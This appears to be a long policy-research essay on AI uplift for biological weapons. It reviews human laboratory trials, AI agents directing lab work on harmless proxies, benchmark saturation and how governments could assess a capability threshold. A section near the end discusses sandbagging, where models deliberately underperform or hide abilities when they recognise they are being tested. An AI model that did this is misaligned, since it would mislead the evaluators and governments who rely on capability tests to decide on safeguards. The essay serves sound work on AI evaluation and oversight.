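This is a strong argument against relying on benchmarks alone. Making uplift the core measure is harder to defend, partly because of the cost. In the Amazon study, experts had to grade about 700 plans at least four times each, or some 2,800 assessments, for one model and one set of scenarios. A laboratory trial also needs premises, materials and supervision.

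Delay is the more serious problem. A large trial can take months, and a better model may be available before it ends. Vaccaro and colleagues propose using past trials to learn how benchmark scores relate to uplift, then predicting a new model's uplift from its scores. Human trials would be saved for spot checks and for models with worrying predictions. The idea is sensible, but there is little data to base the predictions on. They list only nine public evaluations of language models on harmful tasks, and these use different tasks and methods. The relationship between scores and uplift could also change as people move from asking a chatbot questions to giving an agent whole jobs.

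Because trials with real weapons would be unethical, Vaccaro and colleagues suggest scoring tasks on characteristics such as complexity, required knowledge and equipment, and trusting a harmless proxy to the extent that it predicts results on similar tasks. But their procedure for confirming this also measures uplift on the dangerous task, which the proxy was meant to avoid. In practice, researchers can only check proxies against other safe tasks and extrapolate to the dangerous one. Vaccaro and colleagues also set a low standard, accepting in their appendix a correlation of 0.25 between uplift on the proxy and on the real task, which would explain only about 6% of the variation. Even studies of written plans raise an ethical problem, because they produce hundreds of attack plans that somebody has to keep secure.

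Secrecy makes the results hard to check. Of the nine evaluations that Vaccaro and colleagues list, four did not give a sample size and only one made its data public. One person Paskov and colleagues interviewed said it was often unclear from a company's report whether participants had been given a day or a week. Publishing the time allowed and the number of participants would not help an attacker, though some other details would. Paskov and colleagues suggest publishing such basics and giving the rest only to vetted readers.

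The most important objection for independent direction is that uplift measures how much AI helps people, which is little guide to what an AI system can do alone. Suppose that people score 10 on a task alone and 70 with AI, an uplift ratio of seven. The ratio is the same whether the AI system alone scores 20 or 70. If it scores 20, neither the people nor the system could reach 70 separately. But if it scores 70, the system has replaced human judgement on that task, because the people add nothing.

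A second ratio from Vaccaro and colleagues separates these cases. It divides the joint score by the better of the two separate scores, which gives 3.5 in the first case and 1 in the second. A ratio near 1, with a high score for the system alone, would be a warning sign that the system can do the task without the person, which cannot be seen from the uplift figure. The Amazon study included no plans written by the model alone, so it cannot show whether its participants contributed anything or merely passed on the model's answers.

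## What trials with human participants have found

The first large trials covered only written plans. RAND's *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024) found no significant difference between attack plans written with AI and those written with the internet alone. OpenAI's *Building an Early Warning System for LLM-Aided Biological Threat Creation* (2024) tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Those with GPT-4 scored less than one point higher on a ten-point scale, a difference that could have been due to chance.

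Researchers have since run trials in working laboratories, on computer-based biology problems and with experienced biologists. Beginners answer far more questions correctly with AI, but AI has not clearly helped them finish a long piece of laboratory work.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Active Site, a research non-profit, ran the largest laboratory trial so far from June to August 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) reported the results in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. (An LLM is a large language model, the type of AI behind chatbots.)

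The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. The researchers randomly gave 77 of them access to the internet and to AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet, and the researchers blocked their access to AI tools, including the AI summaries in search engines. Each participant could attend up to 39 four-hour sessions.

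The five tasks together modelled the work of building a virus from its known genetic sequence, but used low-risk materials. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Participants received a goal for each task but no method. They had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and could try as often as they liked. The scientists who assessed the results did not know who had used AI.

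Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks (5.2%), against five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates for the separate tasks:

| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Handling small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
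| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The difference in growing cells came closest, and the AI group also succeeded at that task about six days sooner and in fewer attempts. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, compared with 63% of the other group, which was a significant difference. But Hong and colleagues did not adjust for testing several tasks, so one significant result is only modest evidence. They also divided the four main tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

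After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model to get a more precise estimate. The model suggests that AI makes a beginner 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. For the whole core sequence, the estimate is 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Both intervals include 1, the value that would mean AI made no difference.

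The results also show why it is risky to multiply the success rates of separate stages. Nobody could attempt the virus task without first growing the cells. If success at assembling DNA had been unrelated to success at producing the virus, about 3% of the AI group and 2% of the internet group would have completed the core. The actual rates were about two to three times as high, probably because a few able people did well at everything.

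The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, so no participant had to run a whole project. They also supplied the DNA for the virus task, so a failure at the earlier assembly stage did not affect it. After the trial ended, they lowered the threshold for success at producing the virus because they had supplied too little DNA for the original target. They did this before learning who had used AI, so the change is unlikely to have favoured either group.

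### What 153 people can show

Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. Experts and experienced forecasters in a companion survey predicted 12% and 27%. The actual rates were so low that the trial had little statistical power, meaning little chance of detecting a real effect.

Suppose AI doubles the success rate from 5% to 10%. In groups of 77, about four people would succeed without AI and eight with it, and chance alone often produces a gap that large. A trial of this size would detect the doubling about 22% of the time, by the standard formula for a two-sided test at the 0.05 level. Detecting it 80% of the time would require about 435 people in each group.

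Hong and colleagues estimate a higher chance of detecting an effect, partly because they start from the observed success rate of 6.6%. They calculate a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would raise the rate to about 12%, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling, which would raise it to about 17%.

The ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it was 0.79, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62. AI could therefore have cut the success rate by about three quarters, multiplied it by 2.6, or had any effect in between. This makes an enormous effect of mid-2025 models on beginners unlikely, but the data do not rule out an increase from 6.6% to about 17%, which would worry a government.

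A larger trial would be affordable. The original trial cost $1.9 million, according to one of its senior authors, writing for METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models. A trial with 870 people would cost about $11 million if the cost rose in proportion to the number of participants, but it should cost less because most of the expense is fixed. The author considers skilled staff scarcer than money, since the trial took four people more than a year. Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running, so METR proposes running such trials about every six months and using them to check the quicker tests that companies run on each model. No repeat of the trial with newer models appears to have been published.

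The Los Alamos pilot was far smaller. Romero-Severson and colleagues asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to make bacteria produce a precursor of insulin, which took about three days. All ten had the internet, and five also had OpenAI's o1 model. On the first attempt, three of the five with o1 succeeded, compared with one of the five without it. If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would still appear about a quarter of the time.

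After a second attempt, the AI group had four successes. The paper gives the other group's total as three but describes only two, one on each attempt. In groups of five, that discrepancy is as large as some of the effects a trial might try to measure. The pilot is more useful for its advice on designing trials than for its estimate of uplift.

### Beginners at a computer

The results look very different when the work is done entirely on a computer, or "in silico". In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave problems from eight sets of biology tests to 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments. Ten participants from subjects such as English and philosophy alternated between working with AI and without it. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program, and most did a single coding task, either with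 AI or without it. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

Accuracy rose from about 5% without AI to just over 17% with it, or about 3.5 times. The headline finding that people with AI were 4.16 times as accurate misreads an odds ratio, which compares the two groups' odds of being right (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong). The gain is large, and even the low end of the interval for the odds ratio, 2.63, is far above 1.

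Zhang and colleagues had expert scores for four of the tests, and beginners with AI beat the experts on three. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical problems, beginners scored 5% without AI and 28% with it. Experts scored 22%, but they had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI. The comparison shows that AI can bring beginners up to the level experts reach under those limits, which is lower than the level they reach when working on a real problem.

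AI made no measurable difference on one long virology task, where people scored 58% without it and 53% with it. Zhang and colleagues had given everyone the published paper that contained the key method. They suspect that this removed most of the benefit AI could have provided by finding the right source, though they also left out part of the instructions by mistake.

On most of the tests, the best model working alone scored higher than the beginners who were using AI. On one molecular biology test, the model scored 49% and the beginners with AI scored 25%. Vaccaro and colleagues propose dividing the joint score by the better of the two separate scores. Here that gives about 0.5, so the beginners did much worse than if they had submitted the model's answers. This comparison somewhat overstates the models' advantage, because the best model was chosen after the results were known. The clearest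 exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions in many subjects, on which people with AI scored 28% and the best model scored 21%. Some participants had found questions from that exam published in full online, so this result may not mean much.

The finding that a beginner lowers the model's score matters more than the uplift itself for assessing whether AI could direct weapons production independently. It suggests that on problems of this kind, the model has already replaced the human expert's judgement and the beginner mostly hinders it. But these problems had a fixed answer and a clear description of what it should look like, and a laboratory project that has gone wrong has neither.

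Zhang and colleagues also conclude that safeguards barely hindered their participants, because 89.6% of those with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past them. This figure is weaker evidence than it sounds because it comes from participants' written comments rather than a count of blocked requests, and someone who didn't complain about refusals may never have asked for anything the model would refuse.

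### Planning trials with trained biologists

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) reported that only one of seven leading AI companies, Anthropic, had run a trial of this kind. In that trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Amazon's much larger study of written plans followed in July 2026, and Anthropic has since tested people with more training.

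In April 2026 Anthropic described two such trials in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview. (A system card is a developer's published report on a model's abilities and risks.) In the first, biologists with doctorates but no weapons expertise had 16 hours of working time to write a complete laboratory procedure for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked each procedure for 18 critical failures, any one of which would have made the whole procedure fail.

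The 12 people with Mythos Preview made 4.3 critical failures on average, and the ten with the older Claude Opus 4.6 made 6.6. Anthropic reports that the Mythos Preview group wrote significantly better procedures than a control group with only the internet. But the control group had just six people, and the differences between models are hard to interpret. In an earlier trial, biologists with the older Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 failures, fewer than the Opus 4.6 group, although they could spread their 16 hours over four days instead of three.

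AI improved the biologists' documents, but none contained a complete or workable procedure. The best document still had two critical failures, and Anthropic's threshold for concern was an average below 1.8 critical failures.

Anthropic also had the model, working alone as an AI agent with extra tools, write the procedure five times. These attempts averaged 4.0 critical failures, slightly fewer than the biologists using the same model. Five attempts are too few to distinguish the two results, but there is no sign that a doctorate in biology added much. Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern with beginners, though in this trial neither the biologists nor the model succeeded.

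In the second trial, ten biologists used Mythos Preview to plan a catastrophic biological scenario. Expert graders found no plan that was both likely to succeed and much improved by the model. They also noticed that when a participant proposed an unworkable idea, the model tended to elaborate on it instead of objecting. Anthropic describes no group working without AI, so the trial measures the quality of the plans but not uplift.

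A newer exercise suggests that AI can partly make up for a lack of specialist training. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported pairing five biologists with people skilled at using language models. Each team had 16 hours to design a way to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Two teams had specialists in plant disease and three had general microbiologists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell which plans were theirs, and the best general team beat one specialist team on every measure.

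Seven of the nine participants who gave a rating said the task would have been impossible without the model. This is only their opinion, because every team used the model. The specialists' remaining advantage was in spotting technical problems, such as a conflict between two parts of a design that the model had not mentioned. Anthropic's testers found more generally that users caught the model's errors if they knew how to challenge it, and otherwise carried them forward.

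### Why the laboratory results are weaker

A common explanation is that chatbots cannot teach hand skills. The strongest evidence for this in the Active Site trial is that both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Hong and colleagues suggest that demonstrations may convey some skills better than text.

But the results for the separate tasks do not fit this explanation very well. The AI group had its largest lead in growing cells, which depends heavily on clean technique and on judging by eye whether cells are healthy. More than half of the internet group also managed this task, which surprised the researchers. The AI group did slightly worse only in assembling DNA, which required participants to analyse sequences and choose the right pieces and materials. A model could in principle supply this information in writing, but the models often got it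 wrong. People with AI submitted their first request for materials sooner than the others, but they were no quicker to submit a correct one.

The participants may also have used AI badly. Some hardly used it over the eight weeks, and 40% never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failed experiment could help a model diagnose it. (The researchers could not count images sent to Claude, so the true share may be lower.) However, people who used AI more did no better at growing cells, though those who were struggling may have asked for more help, which would hide any benefit. Zhang and colleagues provide better evidence of poor use, since their participants often scored below the models they were using.

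Hong and colleagues point out that experts write the questions in the usual biology tests, using the right technical terms. A beginner in a laboratory has to work out what to ask, put it into words and then judge the answer. A model that answers well-posed questions well may be much less useful to someone who cannot pose them. That would also explain why Anthropic's biologists caught errors that other users missed.

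Zhang and colleagues used largely the same mid-2025 models as Active Site, so the models' age does not explain the gap between the two kinds of trial. It does limit what can be inferred from either trial about current models. Better models should suggest wrong sequences and wrong materials less often, so repeating the DNA task today might well produce a larger difference. Models that are better at recognising their own mistakes would help beginners most, since beginners are the least able to spot those mistakes themselves.

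Low statistical power explains why Active Site's trial could not confirm a modest effect, but it probably does not explain the whole gap between the laboratory and computer results. AI multiplied accuracy by about 3.5 in Zhang and colleagues' trial, while the upper end of the interval for a typical laboratory task was only 2.62. The comparison is rough because the tasks and baselines differed, but it suggests that the models of 2025 helped beginners less in the laboratory than at the computer.

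The most plausible explanation is that the models made errors beginners could not see, many participants did not know how to get more out of the models, and too few people finished for a moderate benefit to show. A lack of hands-on skills probably contributed too, but the trial supports that explanation less than people often assume.

All of these trials tested AI as a tutor or an assistant. In Active Site's trial, the beginner decided when to ask, what to show the model and whether to follow its advice. A trial of independent direction would leave those decisions to the system, which could, for example, require a photograph after every step. The trial would also count how often the product worked. No published trial with beginners in a laboratory appears to have done this, so the 5.2% success rate is weak evidence of what beginners could achieve under a system's direction.

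### Trained people at the bench

There also appears to be no published trial that measures whether AI helps experienced biologists do laboratory work. The trials with trained biologists tested only written plans, and the laboratory trials used beginners. This gap is serious because AI would probably become dangerously helpful to trained people before beginners, so a government that waited for beginners to succeed would recognize the danger late.

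Such trials are harder to run. METR notes that experts are difficult to recruit, success is hard to define when the work is new, and research with possible military uses needs closer supervision. Experts also differ from one another far more than beginners do. One solution is to have each person do two similar tasks, one with AI and one without, and have half of them start with AI. Zhang and colleagues did something similar with their ten non-technical participants. In a laboratory, though, people who start with AI may learn something that helps them with the second task, which would make the benefit of AI look smaller than it is.

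The measure would also have to change, because many experts would succeed without help. The trial should record how long the work takes, how many attempts it needs and how much material it wastes. Active Site found that beginners grew cells about six days sooner with AI, a benefit that a count of successes alone would not show.

*From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, identifies another untested case, in which a beginner uses AI to plan the work, and trained staff or the machines in a cloud laboratory carry it out. The barriers that stopped most of Active Site's participants would then largely disappear, and the computer-based trials would become a better guide to the danger.

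## What AI agents can do in laboratories, and what tests of them show

In the trials with human participants, people made the decisions. Researchers have also given AI agents more of the decisions by connecting them to laboratory equipment or having scientists carry out their instructions. These experiments are the closest published evidence on whether AI can direct production independently. All of them used proxy tasks with harmless products, such as a fluorescent protein or a conductive gel.

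People still did part of the work in every experiment, so judging how far an AI agent could direct the work on its own requires knowing who chose the goal, who handled the materials, and who found and fixed the mistakes.

### A robot running a model's program

*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight AI models on three biology tasks that an agent can do largely by writing code. In one, the agent had to divide a DNA sequence into pieces that a company could make and a laboratory could join. In another, it had to program a liquid-handling robot to join the pieces. The models did worst on the third task, which concerned the safety checks that DNA suppliers make on orders, and several of the newest models refused it altogether.

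Biologists with doctorates or equivalent experience, who could also program, spent up to five hours on each task without AI. They averaged 33% on designing the pieces and 20% on programming the robot. The models scored 70% to 100% on the first task and 51% to 100% on the second. Liu and colleagues suspect that they underestimated the biologists, who would normally use design software instead of writing code and who lost marks for programming errors. The models' lead in biology is therefore probably smaller than this gap.

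Liu and colleagues also tried the robot task in a real laboratory with OpenAI's o4-mini-high, a leading model at the time. A human assistant gave the model the instructions from a commercial kit, photographs of the robot and the positions of the materials. The model calculated the volumes and wrote the program. When the program would not run, the assistant passed on the error message and the model fixed the mistake, which was usually a wrong name for a piece of equipment. The robot then joined the DNA correctly in all three experiments. Three successes out of three are compatible with a true success rate as low as 29%.

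The model did better here than in simulation. Liu and colleagues think this is because the model did not always check its programs in the simulator, whereas the assistant kept trying each program until it ran. The assistant did not supply expertise. But every error came with a message describing the fault, and nothing went wrong with the biology, so the experiment could not show whether the model would have known what to do if the DNA had failed to join.

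Joining pieces supplied by someone else is also only part of a larger job. The UK AI Security Institute has reported that models still have trouble with the full process of designing a plasmid, a small ring of DNA used to carry genes into cells.

### An agent that corrects physical mistakes

Xu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *LabApprentice*, tested an agent on errors that come without an explanation. They gave Claude Opus 5.5 control of a robot arm at a bench at the University of Notre Dame, along with cameras, a balance, a hot plate and an instrument for electrical measurements. They also supplied software that blocked unsafe movements and some written instructions. The model wrote the programs for the tasks and, after each run, saved programs and notes for the next one.

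The five tasks were pouring a set amount of liquid, heating a beaker, splitting water between two dishes, calibrating cells for measuring conductivity, and making a conductive gel. The researchers chose the targets, gave the recipe for the gel and specified which instrument would check each step. A human operator refilled containers, swapped vessels and changed cables when the agent sent a request.

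The water-splitting task gives the clearest evidence of error correction. In the first three runs, the agent never got the right amount into both dishes. During the third, it measured about 0.8 grams of water arriving after it told the arm to stop, so it saved a rule to stop the arm that much earlier. It filled both dishes correctly in the next two runs.

The agent made the gel by combining programs from the other four tasks. The work took 3 hours 39 minutes, not counting waits for the operator, and met all eight of the researchers' criteria. At one point the agent acted as if it were holding a lid that was lying on the bench, then found the lid in its camera images and picked it up again. The agent's two gels had conductivities of 0.71 and 1.12 siemens per metre, and a gel the researchers made by hand from the same recipe measured 0.71. All three are within the range reported for similar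 gels, but the agent's two came from the same mixture and one was over 50% more conductive than the other.

Repeated tasks took 22% to 59% less time by the last run, mostly because the agent had less programming to do. When Xu and colleagues deleted the saved programs and repeated the pouring and splitting tasks, the work took 1.6 to 3.5 times as long. In another run without saved programs, the agent cracked a mould and the operator stopped it. Xu and colleagues ran each condition only once, on one bench with one operator, so they cannot say how often the agent would succeed. They also cite a study in which language models sent 607 procedures to an automated chemistry laboratory, and experts judged only 24.9% of them executable.

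### Biology experiments in a loop

OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) describes an experiment with Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up. People chose the goal of improving cloning, a routine way of copying DNA inside bacteria. In each round, GPT-5 proposed eight to ten changes to one part of the method. Scientists tested them and reported the results without suggesting ideas of their own. The final method produced 79 times as many verified copies as the standard one from the same amount of DNA.

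The figure of 79 is weaker evidence that GPT-5 learned from results than it looks. GPT-5 improved one part of the method over five rounds, for a 2.6-fold gain. Another part contributed a 36-fold gain, but GPT-5 proposed 13 changes to that part in a single round and the scientists kept the best. Many of the promising results from the five rounds also shrank when the scientists retested them, although the best one held up.

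This arrangement resembles independent direction, since GPT-5 made the design decisions and people carried them out. But those people were trained scientists, who could do each step properly without detailed guidance. A robot also carried out one of the AI-modified procedures. Its improvement over the standard method was close to the scientists' (2.13-fold against 2.39-fold), but its bacterial colony counts were about ten times lower. A comparison between two methods can still be valid when the handling is too poor for a production process.

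In a larger project, robots did most of the handling. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) describes how the company connected GPT-5 to Ginkgo Bioworks' cloud laboratory. The task was to make a fluorescent protein as cheaply as possible without living cells, using a mixture of cell extract, DNA and other ingredients. GPT-5 designed the mixtures, and software rejected any that the equipment couldn't make. Robots prepared the remaining mixtures, measured the protein and sent back the data. After six rounds, the cheapest mixture cost $422 per gram of protein, 40% less than the previous record of $698.

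The autonomous lab that Smith, Wong and colleagues describe in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* still relied on people. Staff prepared and loaded the ingredients. In the first round, GPT-5 detected that identical mixtures were giving very different results. Staff reduced the variation by changing stock solutions that the robots could not dispense accurately or whose ingredients were coming out of solution.

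The biggest improvement came in the fourth round, after several changes at once. Staff had improved the DNA and the cell extract, and they gave GPT-5 internet access, data analysis tools and the paper describing the record it was trying to beat. Nobody can say how much of the gain was due to the model. Michael Jewett, whose team had set that record, called the new recipe "broadly similar" to his own, as Buntz (2026), in *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark*, reports. However, GPT-5 had already suggested the most important ingredient swap in Jewett's recipe before it saw the paper. Of the 480 trays of experiments that it designed, only two had fundamental flaws that staff discovered afterwards. (OpenAI's announcement gives the number of trays as 580.)

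### Designing proteins

General-purpose models can now also design new proteins, which until recently required specialist software. On 24 November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported laboratory evidence that proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs attached to all five of their targets. Of the 322 designs, 35 attached (10.9%), and 18 of those were for one target (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins*).

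GPT-6.2 proposed the three-dimensional shapes, a specialist model chose the amino acid sequences, and two more specialist models selected which designs to make. Onava, a protein company, made and tested them. The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialist design model, reported a success rate of 19%, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026), a Chinese news report. RFdiffusion's targets differed from GPT-6.2's, so the comparison is rough.

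GPT-6.2 did better when it started from a known structure. Of 182 redesigned fragments of one type of antibody, 128 still attached to their target. But OpenAI's best internal model was poor at predicting a protein's structure from its sequence. It averaged 0.38 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, while a specialist model averaged 0.93.

Anthropic had published a similar project in August, in which outside companies tested 1,320 designs for 15 targets, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* (2026). pharmaphorum's *Claude Science outperforms experts in protein binder task* reports success rates of 26.7% for Mythos Preview and 22.6% for Claude Opus 4.8, and at least one working design for 14 of the targets.

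A success rate of 10% or 25% is useful in this kind of work because a laboratory can test hundreds of designs at once and discard the failures. It would be much less useful if each attempt took months. A protein that attaches to its target may also have no effect.

People, robots and models divided the work in these experiments as follows:

| Experiment | Chose the goal | Handled the materials | Found and fixed errors | Product |
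|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues' robot trial | Researchers | Robot and human assistant | Model, from error messages the assistant passed on | Correctly joined DNA, three times |
| Xu and colleagues' gel | Researchers | Robot arm, with an operator's help | Mostly the model, from instruments and cameras | Two working gels |
| OpenAI and Red Queen Bio | The two companies | Scientists | Model revised its proposals from the scientists' results | A more efficient cloning method |
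| OpenAI and Ginkgo | The two companies | Robots, with staff preparing and loading | Model revised the mixtures; staff fixed the ingredients | A cheaper way to make a protein |
| OpenAI and Onava | OpenAI | Onava | Specialist models filtered out weak designs | 35 proteins that attached to their targets |

### Why question-and-answer tests lost their value

Laboratory experiments take too long to repeat for every new model, so developers rely heavily on benchmarks. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg (2025) of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, estimated that benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests for biological risk, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. They found that by June 2025 most of the public benchmarks had saturated, meaning that the leading models were close to the maximum score.

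Saturated questions cannot separate good models from better ones. Item response theory, a statistical method that exam designers use, makes the reason clear. In its simplest version, a model with ability θ answers a question of difficulty b correctly with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

Suppose one model's ability is one unit higher than another's. On a question whose difficulty matches the weaker model's ability, the weaker model has a 50% chance of being right and the stronger one has a 73% chance. On a question five units easier, their chances are 99.3% and 99.8%. A tester would need roughly 4,000 of the easier questions to tell the models apart reliably.

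Ho and Berg listed the Virology Capabilities Test as the exception to saturation, and models have continued to improve on it. SecureBio, the non-profit behind both this test and ABC-Bench, later recorded the test's highest score yet from a model that a developer had submitted before release. The test could still rank models at that point. But once the leading models had all outscored the experts, it no longer served its main purpose as a warning, which was to show which models matched a virologist's knowledge.

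Refusals have made the rankings less reliable too. On two other SecureBio tests, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refused between 35% and 90% of the questions. On the questions they answered, they scored higher than the model SecureBio was testing, but they may have refused the ones they would have found hardest. For its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, SecureBio tested the model with OpenAI's biological content filters switched off. GPT-5.6 Sol beat every earlier model on three of four knowledge tests. It also did well on tasks for agents, such as rebuilding published AI tools for biology.

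In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, a RAND report from August, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) applied item response theory to existing benchmarks to find out what new models could do that older ones could not. Many tasks had become uninformative, but some difficult ones still separated the models. Recent improvement was concentrated in difficult tasks thought to matter for real-world risk. A benchmark's average score could hide this improvement, because a large gain on a few hard tasks barely changes the average when models already get everything else right. However, the link between those tasks and real risk is a theory, and better scores on them do not confirm it.

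### Do the tests measure real risk?

Ho and Berg doubt that benchmarks reveal much about whether AI can help an amateur make a biological weapon. A model that does badly is probably not very dangerous, but one that does well may or may not be. In one common test, the model has to find errors that testers inserted into a published procedure, but an attacker could look up the correct version. The tests also leave out hands-on skill and access to a laboratory, which sceptics regard as the main obstacles.

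The developers' other tests are hard for outsiders to interpret. For Claude Opus 4, Anthropic reported a trial in which people using only the internet scored 25%, and it set its threshold for "significant additional risk" at five times that score. Ho and Berg pointed out that this would require a score of 125%, and that Anthropic had not published the range of possible scores. They accept that some secrecy is justified, but not for details like this one.

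They nevertheless thought Anthropic was largely right to tighten its safeguards for that model. The tests did not prove that the model was dangerous, but they could not rule it out.

SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* answers this kind of criticism without mentioning Ho and Berg. It ranks computer-based tests above theoretical arguments and below laboratory trials with people. A benchmark costs tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars to develop and much less to run again, while a large enough laboratory trial costs millions. Developers can repeat a benchmark on every new model and compare the results. A low score can also rule out a danger, provided the testers have brought out the model's full ability. SecureBio compares computer-based tests to the laboratory studies that precede a drug's clinical trials.

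SecureBio makes such tests and so has a stake in them, but it is open about their faults. A model's score can be too high if answers have leaked into its training data, or too low if testers fail to draw out its full abilities. SecureBio also concedes that researchers poorly understand how scores relate to actual harm.

Both sides think that a low score is informative and a high one ambiguous, and both want more laboratory trials. They disagree mainly about how much cheap evidence is worth in the meantime. SecureBio's argument about cost is sound, but its argument that the tests can rule out danger has weakened as models have improved, because the leading models no longer get low scores on most of the older tests. Only harder tests can now rule out danger, and each will be able to do so only until models pass it.

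SecureBio's most promising proposal is to combine laboratory trials with benchmarks. Researchers would study a trial's records to find problems that the AI system failed to help participants solve, then write benchmark questions about them. If newer models answered those questions correctly, a government would have some reason to expect participants to do better in a new trial. Active Site's trial, in which AI often suggested the wrong DNA sequences, would be an obvious place to start. Researchers would still have to repeat the laboratory trial occasionally to check that better answers had led to more successes.

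### Models that underperform on purpose

A low score can rule out danger only if the model performed as well as it could. SecureBio lists sandbagging, where a model may recognise that it is being tested and hide what it can do, among the unsolved problems with its tests. Developers could cause the same problem, because once a high score triggers costly safeguards, they have an incentive to train the model to do badly on the test without removing the underlying ability.

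Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms, is harder to account for than refusal. Liu and colleagues could exclude refused attempts from their scores because the models had cited safety concerns or the developer's system had blocked the request. A deliberate wrong answer looks like an honest mistake, so it would be counted and lower the score. Testers can, for example, check whether a model does well on harmless problems but badly on equally difficult ones with an obvious connection to weapons, but this comparison would not reveal a model that underperformed on both.

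Deliberate underperformance casts doubt only on failures. A model cannot fake joining DNA correctly if a company then sequences the result, so the laboratory successes are real. The failures, such as the cracked mould, were probably genuine too, because nobody has offered a reason why a model would hide its ability to calibrate an instrument. Deliberate underperformance matters most when a developer cites poor results on a weapons-related test as proof that its model is below a threshold.

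### The parts of independent direction

In chemistry, Claude Opus 5.5 came closest to the full definition. It instructed a machine, checked the results, corrected errors and ended with a product that worked. However, it had a recipe and made only a few grams of each gel. Separate evidence of planning comes from ChemCrow, an earlier agent that, according to Xu and colleagues, planned and carried out four chemical syntheses on an automated platform. No published experiment appears to show an agent doing all of this with an unfamiliar process, or moving a process from the bench to industrial equipment, which is a large part of the difficulty of making chemical weapons.

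In biology, GPT-5 has planned experiments, had people and machines carry them out, and used the results to plan the next ones. But both of OpenAI's laboratory projects avoided much of what makes biology hard. The company chose its cloning task partly because the main reaction takes only a day or two to test and, unlike a system based on living cells, has well-defined ingredients. The Ginkgo project optimised reactions that contained no living cells. No agent has yet shown that it can keep a difficult organism alive for weeks and work out why a culture has failed. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's history of weapons programmes suggests that this is the hardest part of the work.

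No one has replaced the trained staff in these biology projects with beginners like those in Hong and colleagues' trial. A cloud laboratory would remove much of the need for manual skill, but its staff would still prepare materials and could refuse the work.

There appears to be no comparable public experiment for nuclear weapons. A nuclear programme could use an agent that can write engineering software or control instruments. Harmless engineering projects could test how well such an agent directs a long technical job, but even complete success would not supply the fissile material a weapon needs.

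## How a state could decide that the threshold has been crossed

Tests of AI systems produce scores, success rates and a few finished products. To act on these results, a government has to use them to reach a finding about a particular model and then decide how to respond. The United States already has an agency that can assess models, but as Hoefer observed in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (2026), the country has no published standard for which findings lead to which restrictions. No other government appears to have published one for weapons production either, but governments and companies already carry out most of the necessary steps separately.

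### The steps of an assessment

The government would first write down the threshold. For independent direction, a hypothetical threshold would require that the system guide teams with no training in biology through a harmless project as hard as making a weapon, that at least one team in five finish within six months, and that no expert make any of the decisions. The numbers are debatable, but setting them before the tests stops officials from choosing them to suit the result.

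Assessors then need access to the model with its safeguards, to see what an ordinary customer could get from it, and without them, to see what it can do and roughly what a thief would have. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026) reports that developers may give American testers models with reduced or removed safeguards. Assessors should also have the tools and scaffolding that a capable user would add. Anyone can test an open-weight model without permission, but a government that waits for its release will reach its finding after copies have spread.

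Some of the tests should be open and some classified. Other researchers can check an open test, though its answers may leak into training data. A classified test can draw on knowledge of real weapons programmes and use questions that would be dangerous to publish, but few people can check its quality. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests keeping the detailed tests classified and publishing a simpler screen, based on computing power or capability, so that developers know whether they face a review.

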